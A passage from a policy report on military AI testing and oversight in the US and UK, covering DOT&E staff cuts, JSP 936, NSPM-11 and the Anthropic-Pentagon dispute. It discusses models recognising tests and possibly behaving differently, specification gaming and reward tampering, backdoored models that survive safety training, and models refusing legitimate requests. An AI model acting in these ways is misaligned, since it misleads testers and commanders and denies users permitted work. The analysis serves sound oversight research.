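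In the 2025 results that CNAS cited, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test at a rate close to the 80 percent in this example. Its predecessor's rate was below 10 percent, so testers cannot assume that a method that worked on one version will work on the next.

These figures do not show that Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test. A model can notice a test and act as it would otherwise, in which case all 300 trials are valid evidence of its behaviour. The figures also do not show how often a model would recognise a military exercise, which might look more or less realistic than a laboratory scenario. Because the figures depend on visible signs, they could miss cases where a model recognises a test without showing it, and part of the increase might come from the newer model expressing its suspicions more often.

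The measurement also has little relevance to ordinary recognition software, which does not reason about its situation. This software can still do better in tests than in use, for example if every target on the test range has the same fresh paint and the software learns to rely on it. That would be brittleness, and testers could correct it by varying the paint. Evaluation awareness is harder to correct because a capable model may detect clues that the testers have not thought of.

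Manual 5000.101 does not mention evaluation awareness. Its rule about withheld test data stops developers from training on the answers, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar exercise as a test.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

These problems call for skilled testers, but on 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), reduced the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly.

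Counts of the original staff vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a civilian staff of 82. A breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. By every count, the order cut more than 60 percent of civilian posts or staff, though the office has since regained some posts. GAO's breakdown lists groups for air, naval, land, space and cyber systems but none for AI.

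DOT&E also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173 in the 2025 fiscal year, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because it reviewed which programmes met its criteria and merged some entries. By GAO's figures, the office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts. With 173 programmes, it would have nearly six per post if it had 30 posts, and just under four if it had 45.

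Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more work, some of it in fields they did not know well. They identified a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, both of which the directive lists as causes of failure. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) adds that staff lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) pointed out that GAO did not identify a weapon to which this had happened.

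DOT&E still finds serious faults. In the 2025 fiscal year, it judged only 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) fully effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. It considered testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, similar to earlier years. The numbers of systems and cases are small, and the fiscal year began almost eight months before the cuts, so these figures are not a good measure of the cuts' effects.

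Outsiders may find it harder to judge later results. Senator Warren's office complained in a letter that all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from DOT&E's website by 31 July 2026. The Pentagon says the cuts to DOT&E will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

The office responsible for the Pentagon's wider AI safeguards is also understaffed. In February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. GAO's October 2026 report recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing problem.

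### The case for faster testing

Supporters of reform have a good argument that the old process was too slow for AI. Suppose a developer updates a model every three months and an operational test takes six months. By the time the results arrive, the developer has replaced the tested version twice. Troops might then have to choose between an old model that has been tested and a better one that hasn't.

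In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully follow good practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and gathering feedback from users. The gaps were largest in the rules for the programmes that account for most spending on weapons. These findings support changing the process but not cutting the staff, because early and repeated tests need testers more often. In its review of the DOT&E cuts, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle.

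The letter from Senator Warren's office also quotes GAO's concern that the armed services might be using fast-track development routes to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route. After the cuts, Congress passed a defence act for the 2026 fiscal year that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Congress's recent defence bills also cover AI assessment.

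CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), published two months before the cuts, proposed ways to make testing faster and better. It recommended shared simulation tools, so that each programme does not have to build its own, and safety rules for test ranges that reflect the lower risk to life when a vehicle has no crew. It also recommended that contracts state which parts of a system use AI, since testers may otherwise overlook them.

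CNAS's most useful proposal for dealing with wrong goals is that developers, testers and operators should keep revising their measures together, because a system with good technical scores may not perform well in operations. An operator in such a discussion about version B could ask why the testers were counting sightings rather than launchers. However, the paper's summary lists AI's special difficulties as being hard to explain and sensitive to its training data. It does not mention wrong goals, which CNAS treated as a separate problem a year later in *Off Target*.

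DOT&E now wants to greatly reduce the separation between contractors' tests, tests during development and operational tests. This should reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix. But the manual's independent test data is valuable only if developers cannot see it. If they could, they might adjust a model until it passed those tests, and a high score would no longer show how well the model handled anything new.

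## Britain's defence AI strategy and rules

British rules cover several kinds of AI that the Pentagon's testing manual leaves out. The most detailed rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It applies to both armed and unarmed systems, and covers reinforcement learning in command and autonomous systems, large language models in personnel work, and software that recommends courses of action. Version B, the unarmed drone that circles one launcher for points, would have to meet its requirements.

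JSP 936 implements a policy that the ministry set out in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and a companion paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). None of the three documents mentions specification gaming or goal misgeneralization, but some of their requirements could help a team find either.

### How the ministry describes failure

In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence comes close to separating brittleness from wrong goals when it compares machines with people. It says machines are good at "doing things right", such as processing large data sets quickly, while people are good at "doing the right things", such as weighing incomplete information in light of their values. The ministry concludes that people and machines should normally work in teams. This division of labour assumes that a person sets the machine's goal, but Version B's goal came from its training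 score.

The strategy also lists reasons why military AI might behave unexpectedly. The users of a system may intend the behaviour, several systems may interact in unforeseen ways, or an enemy may have hacked or manipulated a system. Some systems will malfunction, especially if armed forces cut corners to field them quickly. Like the list of causes in Directive 3000.09, this one omits badly chosen or badly learned objectives.

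*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* lists "unpredictability" among its challenges, particularly in new or complex environments, which is close to brittleness. In a separate entry, "Unintended Consequences and Incentives", the Ministry of Defence discusses the incentives that AI creates for people. For example, if a logistics program sent extra fuel to units that reported shortages, officers might exaggerate their shortages. The entry also covers unintended effects on other systems. Although its title sounds like specification gaming, it does not mention the incentives that training gives the AI itself.

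The paper also uses the word "align" differently from AI researchers. The ministry wants its "use of the technology" to align with its values and those of British society, so the word describes the ministry's conduct rather than a system's objective. Version B's count could still mislead the ministry even if it used the system lawfully and for a good purpose.

JSP 936 defines dependability as how far a user can rely on the "safe, secure and correct operation" of a system in a given context. A system is reliable if its behaviour "meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria", and robust if it responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. The definition of reliability rules out wrong goals as well as breakdowns, because a system that satisfies its design document but misses the intended outcome is not reliable.

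The strategy goes further than most defence documents in telling officials to consider "extreme and even existential risks". But it does not describe these risks, and it only requires officials to keep a broad perspective and adapt risk management to the uncertainty. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that commented on drafts of the strategy, recommended an advisory panel specifically on extreme risks from defence AI. The ministry already had an AI ethics panel, but by June 2022 it had played no part in the ministry's policies on autonomous weapons or AI safety. JSP 936 does not create a panel on extreme risks, but it does require teams to safely halt development or use when "catastrophic risks are present", whatever the cause.

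| Term | Meaning in the British documents | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Behaviour that meets the intended outcomes | Set performance targets and show that the system meets them |
| Robustness | Coping with inputs outside the intended design | Define and demonstrate a suitable response to inputs the team can reasonably expect |
| Unintended behaviour | Mainly bias, harm and side effects | Analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias; monitor and reduce harms |
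| Loss of control | The phrase does not appear; the ministry instead requires "meaningful human control" | State where people exercise control and who is accountable |
| Extreme risk | "Existential" risks in the strategy, "catastrophic" ones in JSP 936 | Keep a broad perspective; halt the work until the risk is manageable |

### From first idea to retirement

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Before designing the reconnaissance drone, a British team must seek legal advice, identify everyone the drone might affect and assess the ethical risks. If those risks are major or worse, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

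Next the team writes high-level requirements, which describe what the software should do. With ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this is often impossible with machine learning, because the behaviour comes from training. The team must therefore show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet "the intent" of the high-level requirement.

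This clause is better suited to catching specification gaming than anything in the Pentagon's directive or testing manual. A reviewer who compared version B's training score with its requirement would see that ten photographs of one launcher earn as much as one photograph of each of ten launchers. JSP 936 also recommends, but does not require, that developers justify and document the measures they use to optimise a design. Those measures would include the training score, but a hurried team could skip this step.

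The team must then prepare separate data for training, its own tests and verification by an independent team. Where possible, the verification data should come from a separate collection and include unusual cases. If the developers of the drone that learned to follow fuel trucks divided one collection of photographs into three, trucks would stand beside the launchers in all three parts, and the independent team would miss the mistake. JSP 936 also recommends checking that each part has the same characteristics as the whole, which would preserve the misleading pattern. The ministry warns that AI can rely on different features of the data than a person would, but only in a paragraph about synthetic data.

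Testing has two parts. Verification checks whether the team built the system correctly, and validation checks whether the system meets its users' needs. The team must test the drone across its intended operating conditions, including their limits, and show that it behaves safely outside them. These tests would expose version A's weakness in smoke. Validation could expose version B's circling, but users may not know that their needs have gone unmet, so testers would need their own count of the launchers.

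Once the drone is in service, its operators must monitor its surroundings and its performance. After any update, the team must test old behaviours as well as new ones. If the drone behaves outside acceptable bounds, its operators must withdraw it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. The team should also identify other sources of information, such as a second drone, wherever AI advises an operator.

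The ministry thinks AI systems may need to be "self-defending and self-monitoring, with minimal manual interference" for security. This makes sense against hackers, who may act faster than people can respond, but it could cause trouble when a system has the wrong goal and people have to correct it. Engineers would need to ensure that the system's defences did not block legitimate corrections.

JSP 936 applies until disposal but gives few instructions about retirement, beyond planning for obsolete hardware, software and data. Its rules on reuse are more helpful. If another team wanted version B's flight control for a new drone, the risk owner would first have to get information about its known errors and weaknesses. That information would include the circling only if someone had already noticed it.

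### Who owns the risk

Responsibility is spread across the ministry. Risk owners must judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence justifies relying on it. Each major branch must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that suitable checks are in place. When developers hand a system over to another branch, that branch's officer must understand and accept the risk. Each branch's board must send the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by evidence.

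A project's ethical risk rating determines who must approve it. The second permanent secretary, or occasionally a minister, decides on critical and severe risks. Major risks go to a committee that oversees the whole of defence, while the branch itself can approve moderate and minor ones.

Teams base the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This could lead a team to overlook a wrong goal. Suppose a team rates the danger of miscounted launchers as major, then plans to train the drone on smoky photographs. If it assumes this training will fix the miscounting, it might lower the rating to moderate, and its own branch could then approve the project. But the drone would still circle one launcher, because the team treated a safeguard against brittleness as if it also reduced the risk from a wrong goal.

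The ministry describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. Every major branch had appointed its senior officer by the time of a 2025 report, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The assessment toolkit was not available to the public, according to Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*, which made it harder for outsiders to check how teams rate risks. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of carrying out JSP 936. The ministry had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. By then the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The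 United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.

### The House of Lords inquiry

Before the ministry published JSP 936, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, spent most of 2023 examining AI in weapons. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The committee's own report, also called *Proceed with Caution*, appeared on 1 December 2023 and found that the ministry's aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had "not lived up to reality".

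Some of the evidence concerned brittleness. Laura Nolan, a software engineer and member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the committee that people adapt easily to one another and to a changing situation, while even the most advanced AI systems could not. Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told* reports that witnesses also feared automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. This bias would weaken human supervision of a system whether it was brittle or competently pursued the wrong goal.

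In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a speaker doubted that there were proven methods for testing systems whose behaviour varies, since the same test may give different results each time. This is a real difficulty, but a system can behave unpredictably and still consistently pursue the wrong goal. For example, Version B might circle a different launcher on every flight, depending on which it saw first, and still find only one each time.

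The Ministry of Defence (2024) gives the government's answers in *The Government Response to the Report*, its official reply to the committee.

| The committee recommended | The government replied |
|---|---|
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | No: others might use an official definition as the starting point for a ban |
| Keep weapons under human control from design to deployment | Agreed, with the kind of control depending on the context |
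| Train operators to understand a weapon's limits and override it | Agreed, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Show Parliament an effective system of legal reviews for AI weapons, including those that keep learning | Called legal reviews important, alongside other checks before, during and after use |

The disagreement over definitions has little effect on which failures the rules address. The committee wanted to classify weapons by how much they do without an operator, but a weapon can be brittle or have the wrong goal at any level of autonomy. Its recommendation on legal reviews was more relevant because it could catch a goal that shifted with further learning. The committee wanted the government to set thresholds for repeating a weapon's legal review if its behaviour changed after deployment. JSP 936 later required new tests after every update, though these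 are not legal reviews.

When the House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, one committee member recalled Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The speaker therefore urged caution with AI in weapons and hoped that future international summits on AI safety would discuss such weapons. Hawking was warning about extremely capable AI, whereas Nolan was worried about AI that cannot cope with changed circumstances. "Proceed with caution" is reasonable advice in both cases, but it is too general for a project team to work out what to test.

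### Can a dependable system do the wrong thing?

Under the ministry's own definitions, a drone that consistently circles one launcher is neither dependable nor reliable. Dependability requires correct operation, and reliability requires behaviour that meets the intended outcomes. An official would have stronger grounds for rejecting such a system under JSP 936 than under Directive 3000.09, because the directive's definition of failure fits wrong goals less well.

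In practice, a team shows that a system is reliable by meeting performance targets, but those targets may repeat the mistake in the training score. JSP 936 lets teams argue that AI is acceptable if it carries no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. Suppose human observers find 11 of the 20 launchers (55 percent) in smoke. Version B confirms its launcher in 60 percent of its photographs, so a careless team could report that it outperforms people, even though it has found only one of the 20 launchers (5 percent).

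The Ministry of Defence also accepts that some systems may give wrong individual answers as long as the overall outcome is acceptable. Version B has the opposite problem. Every photograph in its 60 sightings does show a launcher, so a team checking them one at a time would find no errors, but the total misleads the commander. JSP 936 does not spell out this case. It also has no separate term for people's ability to direct a system towards the goal they want, whereas American policy in 2026 defined steerability alongside reliability.

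The ministry only recommends that developers justify their training scores. Requiring them to do so would make version B easier to catch, but it would do little about the truck-following drone, whose score was right. For that, the ministry would also need to require separately collected verification data. Neither change would help if a model recognised the tests and behaved differently in them, a possibility JSP 936 does not mention.

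## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the presidential memorandum that followed

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the American armed forces to accept "imperfect alignment" as a consequence of moving fast with AI. He did not define the phrase. In June, after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, President Trump signed a memorandum that defines four properties military AI should have, though it does not use the word "alignment". One of them, steerability, concerns the objectives a system pursues, a subject the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover.

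### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum dated 9 January, sets out the department's aim of becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The nearest official definition of alignment is in an online lexicon from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which describes it as a measure of whether generative AI models "represent human preferences or values" in their behaviour and outputs. The lexicon credits this wording to a 2022 list of keywords for BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. CNAS says its paper uses the narrower technical sense, in which an aligned system pursues the objectives people intend.

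The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. The robotic claw that hovered in front of a camera satisfied the people rating it, so its behaviour matched their stated preferences, but it never grasped the ball. The lexicon's definition also covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to version B, the hypothetical drone that learned by trial and error to circle one launcher.

A separate entry, "alignment problem", comes closer to specification gaming. It suggests that a model's answers may offend people's moral or aesthetic preferences because the model "optimizes for tractable answers" to complex social problems. Version B also optimised for something easy to count, but its task, finding launchers, is not a social problem. The lexicon explains what a reward function is but has no entry for reward hacking or misalignment. It deals with brittleness more directly, defining robust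 AI as resilient to significant changes in its input data and to attacks.

Hegseth's strategy suggests two further meanings. One is freedom from ideological bias. He bars models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and gives the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The other is obedience to the chain of command. He wants models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and orders officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days.

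A system can have any of these qualities without the others, as the following examples show. The chatbot is invented.

| System | Free of ideological bias? | Obeys orders? | Pursues the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B, which circles one launcher | Yes | Yes: it leaves the valley when told to | No |
| The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot that slants its political answers but translates intercepted messages accurately | No | Yes | Yes, when translating |

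Version B would pass a test for political slant, and its maker might willingly sign an "any lawful use" contract, but the buyer would not learn from either fact that the drone had located only one launcher.

Hegseth may have meant only that offices should not wait until all their plans agree. Elsewhere in the strategy, "align" describes plans and policies, as when he orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to ensure that existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. CNAS takes the sentence to be about AI systems, which is the more natural reading in a document about AI, but the wording allows either. On the first reading, Hegseth accepted some poorly coordinated plans, whereas on CNAS's he accepted systems that might pursue goals nobody intended. An official in a hurry could cite the sentence to justify either.

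### The case for speed

Hegseth argues that AI companies release better models so often that a force which takes years to adopt one will be using outdated tools, possibly against an enemy with current ones. CNAS considers this urgency appropriate and notes that China's military has been looking to integrate language models into its command and intelligence systems. Hegseth wants the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. He also launched seven projects, each required to demonstrate something to its users within six months, and he wants feedback from operators in days rather than years.

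This argument is strong when the danger is brittleness. If a new recognition program works better in smoke, then during every month of delay version A misses launchers that the new program could have found. The Department of War says models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", which is a good reason to replace old ones.

The argument is weaker for AI that pursues the wrong goal, because extra capability can make that problem worse. Hegseth also told officials to base funding decisions mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Version B could score well on use, since commanders like a drone that reports 60 sightings. Its score for mission impact would depend on whether anyone counted launchers.

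Whether the risks of delay outweigh the risks of a faulty system depends on the system. Suppose that three months of testing causes 10 units of harm through missed opportunities, and that skipping it creates a 5 percent chance of fielding a serious fault the tests would have caught. In a program that drafts routine letters, the fault might do 20 units of harm. Skipping the tests then causes 0.05 × 20, or 1 unit of harm on average, so it makes sense to field the program at once. In a program that chooses targets, the fault might do 1,000 units of harm, so skipping the tests causes 50 units on average and testing is worth the wait. These numbers are invented, but the strategy covers both kinds of program. One of its projects offers AI models to three million military and civilian staff, and another develops AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

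The strategy requires officials to eliminate "blockers" that hinder rapid fielding, and it lists testing and certification among them. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual are department policies, so the board could presumably waive parts of them.

The 30-day target also limits how much testers can learn. At five realistic exercises a day, they can complete 150. If none of those exercises produces a failure, the results support a claim that the failure rate is below 2 percent (by the rule of dividing three by the number of trials). That rate might be acceptable for an office assistant but not for a weapon. The testers then have to start again when a new model arrives.

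### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic had good relations with the Pentagon until late 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

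The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended these exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), giving a different kind of reason for each. His objection to mass surveillance is about permitted uses. He argued that AI could combine legally purchased records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. A better model would make this worse, because the harm comes from the AI doing what its user wants.

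Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that they needed oversight and guardrails that did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

"Reliable" could refer to either failure, and Amodei did not say which he meant. In a January email to the Pentagon, he said the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". "Edge cases" suggests brittleness, and so does the offer of research, since more work usually improves a brittle system.

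One of Anthropic's worries about surveillance was closer to the risk of AI pursuing a wrong goal. The company told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an analyst might ask for a suspect's known contacts, and the model might also compile files on 400 neighbours. A more capable model should make this mistake less often if the cause was a misread request, but it might compile even more files if the cause was training that rewarded thoroughness.

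The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the general problem more clearly than either side did in public. The court wrote in its order that language models can give answers that "diverge from the goals of the people that trained them" or reflect mistaken judgments in their training data, and that these risks increase when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

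### The Pentagon's reply

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied in his statement that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

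On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He had a serious point about authority, because voters can hold a president, but not a company's chief executive, responsible for how the armed forces use a lawful tool. But this does not address the objection about reliability, because version A would still miss eight launchers in smoke even though sending it to count them would be lawful.

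Three days later, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and of "hidden biases or backdoors".

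The court found no evidence that Anthropic could do these things. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the company cannot view, alter or shut down the copies that the Pentagon uses. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. These limits answer the fear of tampering but do not show that the model will keep working well. Version A's software does not change either, yet it performs worse in smoke. A model that never changes will also keep any wrong goal it learned in training.

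The court noted that nothing in the government's record explained why testing would fail to find hidden biases. CNAS describes an experiment that could have strengthened the Pentagon's argument. Anthropic's own researchers trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared and then to do harm. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. But any company's model could have the same problem, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The experiment therefore justifies examining every supplier's training more closely, but it does not justify excluding one supplier.

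OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal message that the news site The Information later published. A layer that screens users' requests can enforce limits on permitted uses. Catching a model that pursues the wrong goal would require examining what the model does after it accepts a legitimate request, and the layer could still miss some cases.

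The table sorts the main objections in the dispute.

| Objection | Raised by | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values | Anthropic | Permitted uses |
| Claude might collect more than its user intended | Anthropic | The model: misunderstanding or a wrong goal |
| Leading models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons | Anthropic | The model: mainly brittleness |
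| A company must not have a veto over lawful operations | Pentagon | Permitted uses |
| Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation | Pentagon | Sabotage |
| AI models are vulnerable to manipulation | Pentagon | The model: brittleness |
| Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors | Pentagon | Sabotage or a wrong goal |

Both sides therefore worried about how the model would behave. Joint tests might have settled some of these worries, but could not have settled who decides which lawful uses to permit. Michael still thought an agreement was possible on 4 March, when he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The department's letter designating Anthropic a supply chain risk arrived the same day.

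### Two courts, two outcomes

The scope of the ban was disputed from the start. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the letter covered only customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

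In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, Parloff reports on the website Lawfare. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government's remaining argument amounted to a lack of "trust" in a company that had criticised it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

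The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, upheld the other designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, finding the designation reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

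Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. This kind of failure differs from brittleness, and whether it counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions matter, because a model that refuses a request may be doing exactly what its developer intended and the opposite of what its user wants.

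Something similar had already happened on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model to its needs. Adapting a model for the armed forces may be harder. CNAS notes that developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require secrecy, deception and the use of force. A model needs to do these things when someone with authority orders them, without starting to do them in other work.

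Two of the three appeals judges had also shown concern about AI itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying the model "might not work in ways the government wants" and was "still unpredictable". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These worries cover both brittleness and wrong goals, but they would apply even to a model from a supplier the government trusted completely, so replacing Anthropic would not resolve them.

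In both rulings, the judges considered whether Hegseth had acted within the law. They did not decide whether Anthropic's technical claim about Claude's reliability for autonomous weapons was correct.

### Four properties in the June memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June, while both cases were pending. The memorandum, published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems. It requires them to ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines each property separately.

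| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Applied to the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Version A comes close in clear weather |
| Robustness | Maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Version A falls short in smoke |
| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives | Version B pursues its score faithfully, but the score is wrong |
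| Controllability | Being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it | An operator can redirect version B, but only after noticing the circling |

This is a clear improvement on the January strategy. The definitions make it clear that making a system robust does not make it steerable. The phrase "internal behavior" is also well chosen, because it suggests changing what the system pursues rather than only blocking some of its actions. A filter that stopped version B from photographing a launcher twice would change its behaviour but not its goal, and the drone might learn to photograph the launcher from a new angle that the filter didn't detect.

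However, whether a system counts as steerable depends on what the "given set of objectives" means. Version B is perfectly steerable if the objectives are the score its developers wrote, since it does everything it can to raise that score, but not if they are what the commander wants. The definition fits the truck-following drone better, because the drone learned to look for trucks even though its developers gave it the right score. They had failed to steer it on either reading. Agencies could resolve this ambiguity by requiring developers to show that the objective they gave the system matches the purpose of the mission, as Britain's rules already do for training algorithms and data.

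The memorandum sets a narrower duty to test than to design. It calls for rigorous testing to assure the "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability" of AI systems, but not their robustness, steerability or controllability. Under a separate clause, agencies are to give priority to research on reliability and those three properties. An agency could therefore say that its supplier had designed a system to be steerable, fund research on steerability and never test whether the system pursued the right goal. A tester could reply that a system with the wrong goal does not "perform as required" and so is not reliable, but that argument holds only if the written requirement describes the mission properly.

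The June text deals separately with the three things "alignment" might have meant in January, so readers can tell which one an official means. Ideological bias comes under accountability, along with censorship and unlawful surveillance. The chain of command has its own definition, and the update to Directive 3000.09 must ensure that AI systems respect it. Whether a system pursues the objective it was given comes under steerability.

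### Does a wrong goal count as an incident?

NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", in wording that fits brittleness much better. The term means preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether intentional or not, with technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks given as examples.

On a narrow reading, degradation means getting worse, as version A does in smoke. Version B has circled one launcher since its first flight, so it has not degraded in this sense. Better software would even raise its count of sightings, which a dashboard would show as an improvement. "Recovery" also makes little sense for version B, because it has no earlier, sound state to return to.

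Anthropic's Hacker-Opus, which carried out simulated cyberattacks to get a higher score, is a harder case. If such a model stole data, the theft might count as spillage. If it only tampered with its own reward, its measured performance would go up and no data would have to leave the system, so the tampering would not be an incident on the narrow reading.

A broader reading measures performance against the mission. If version B replaced the human observers who found 11 launchers in smoke, performance would fall from 11 launchers to 1 without anyone intending it. The word "including" before the examples shows that the list is not complete. NSPM-11 also defines controllability by a system's operation and "outcomes", which supports considering results in the field.

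The broad reading is legitimate, but it works only after someone has measured the right thing, because an incident team usually starts work when an alarm goes off or a user complains, and Version B would cause neither. Computer security staff are also likely to adopt the narrow reading, since the memorandum defines AI security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the standard aims of their profession.

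The phrase "AI incident response" appears in the memorandum only in its own definition, so for now the definition doesn't require any agency to do anything. It will matter if officials copy it into the rules that NSPM-11 orders, or if it competes with the definitions of incidents in Congress's defence bills. Adding a few words, such as "or behaviour inconsistent with the intended objective", would remove the doubt about what the definition covers.

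### Who can switch a system off

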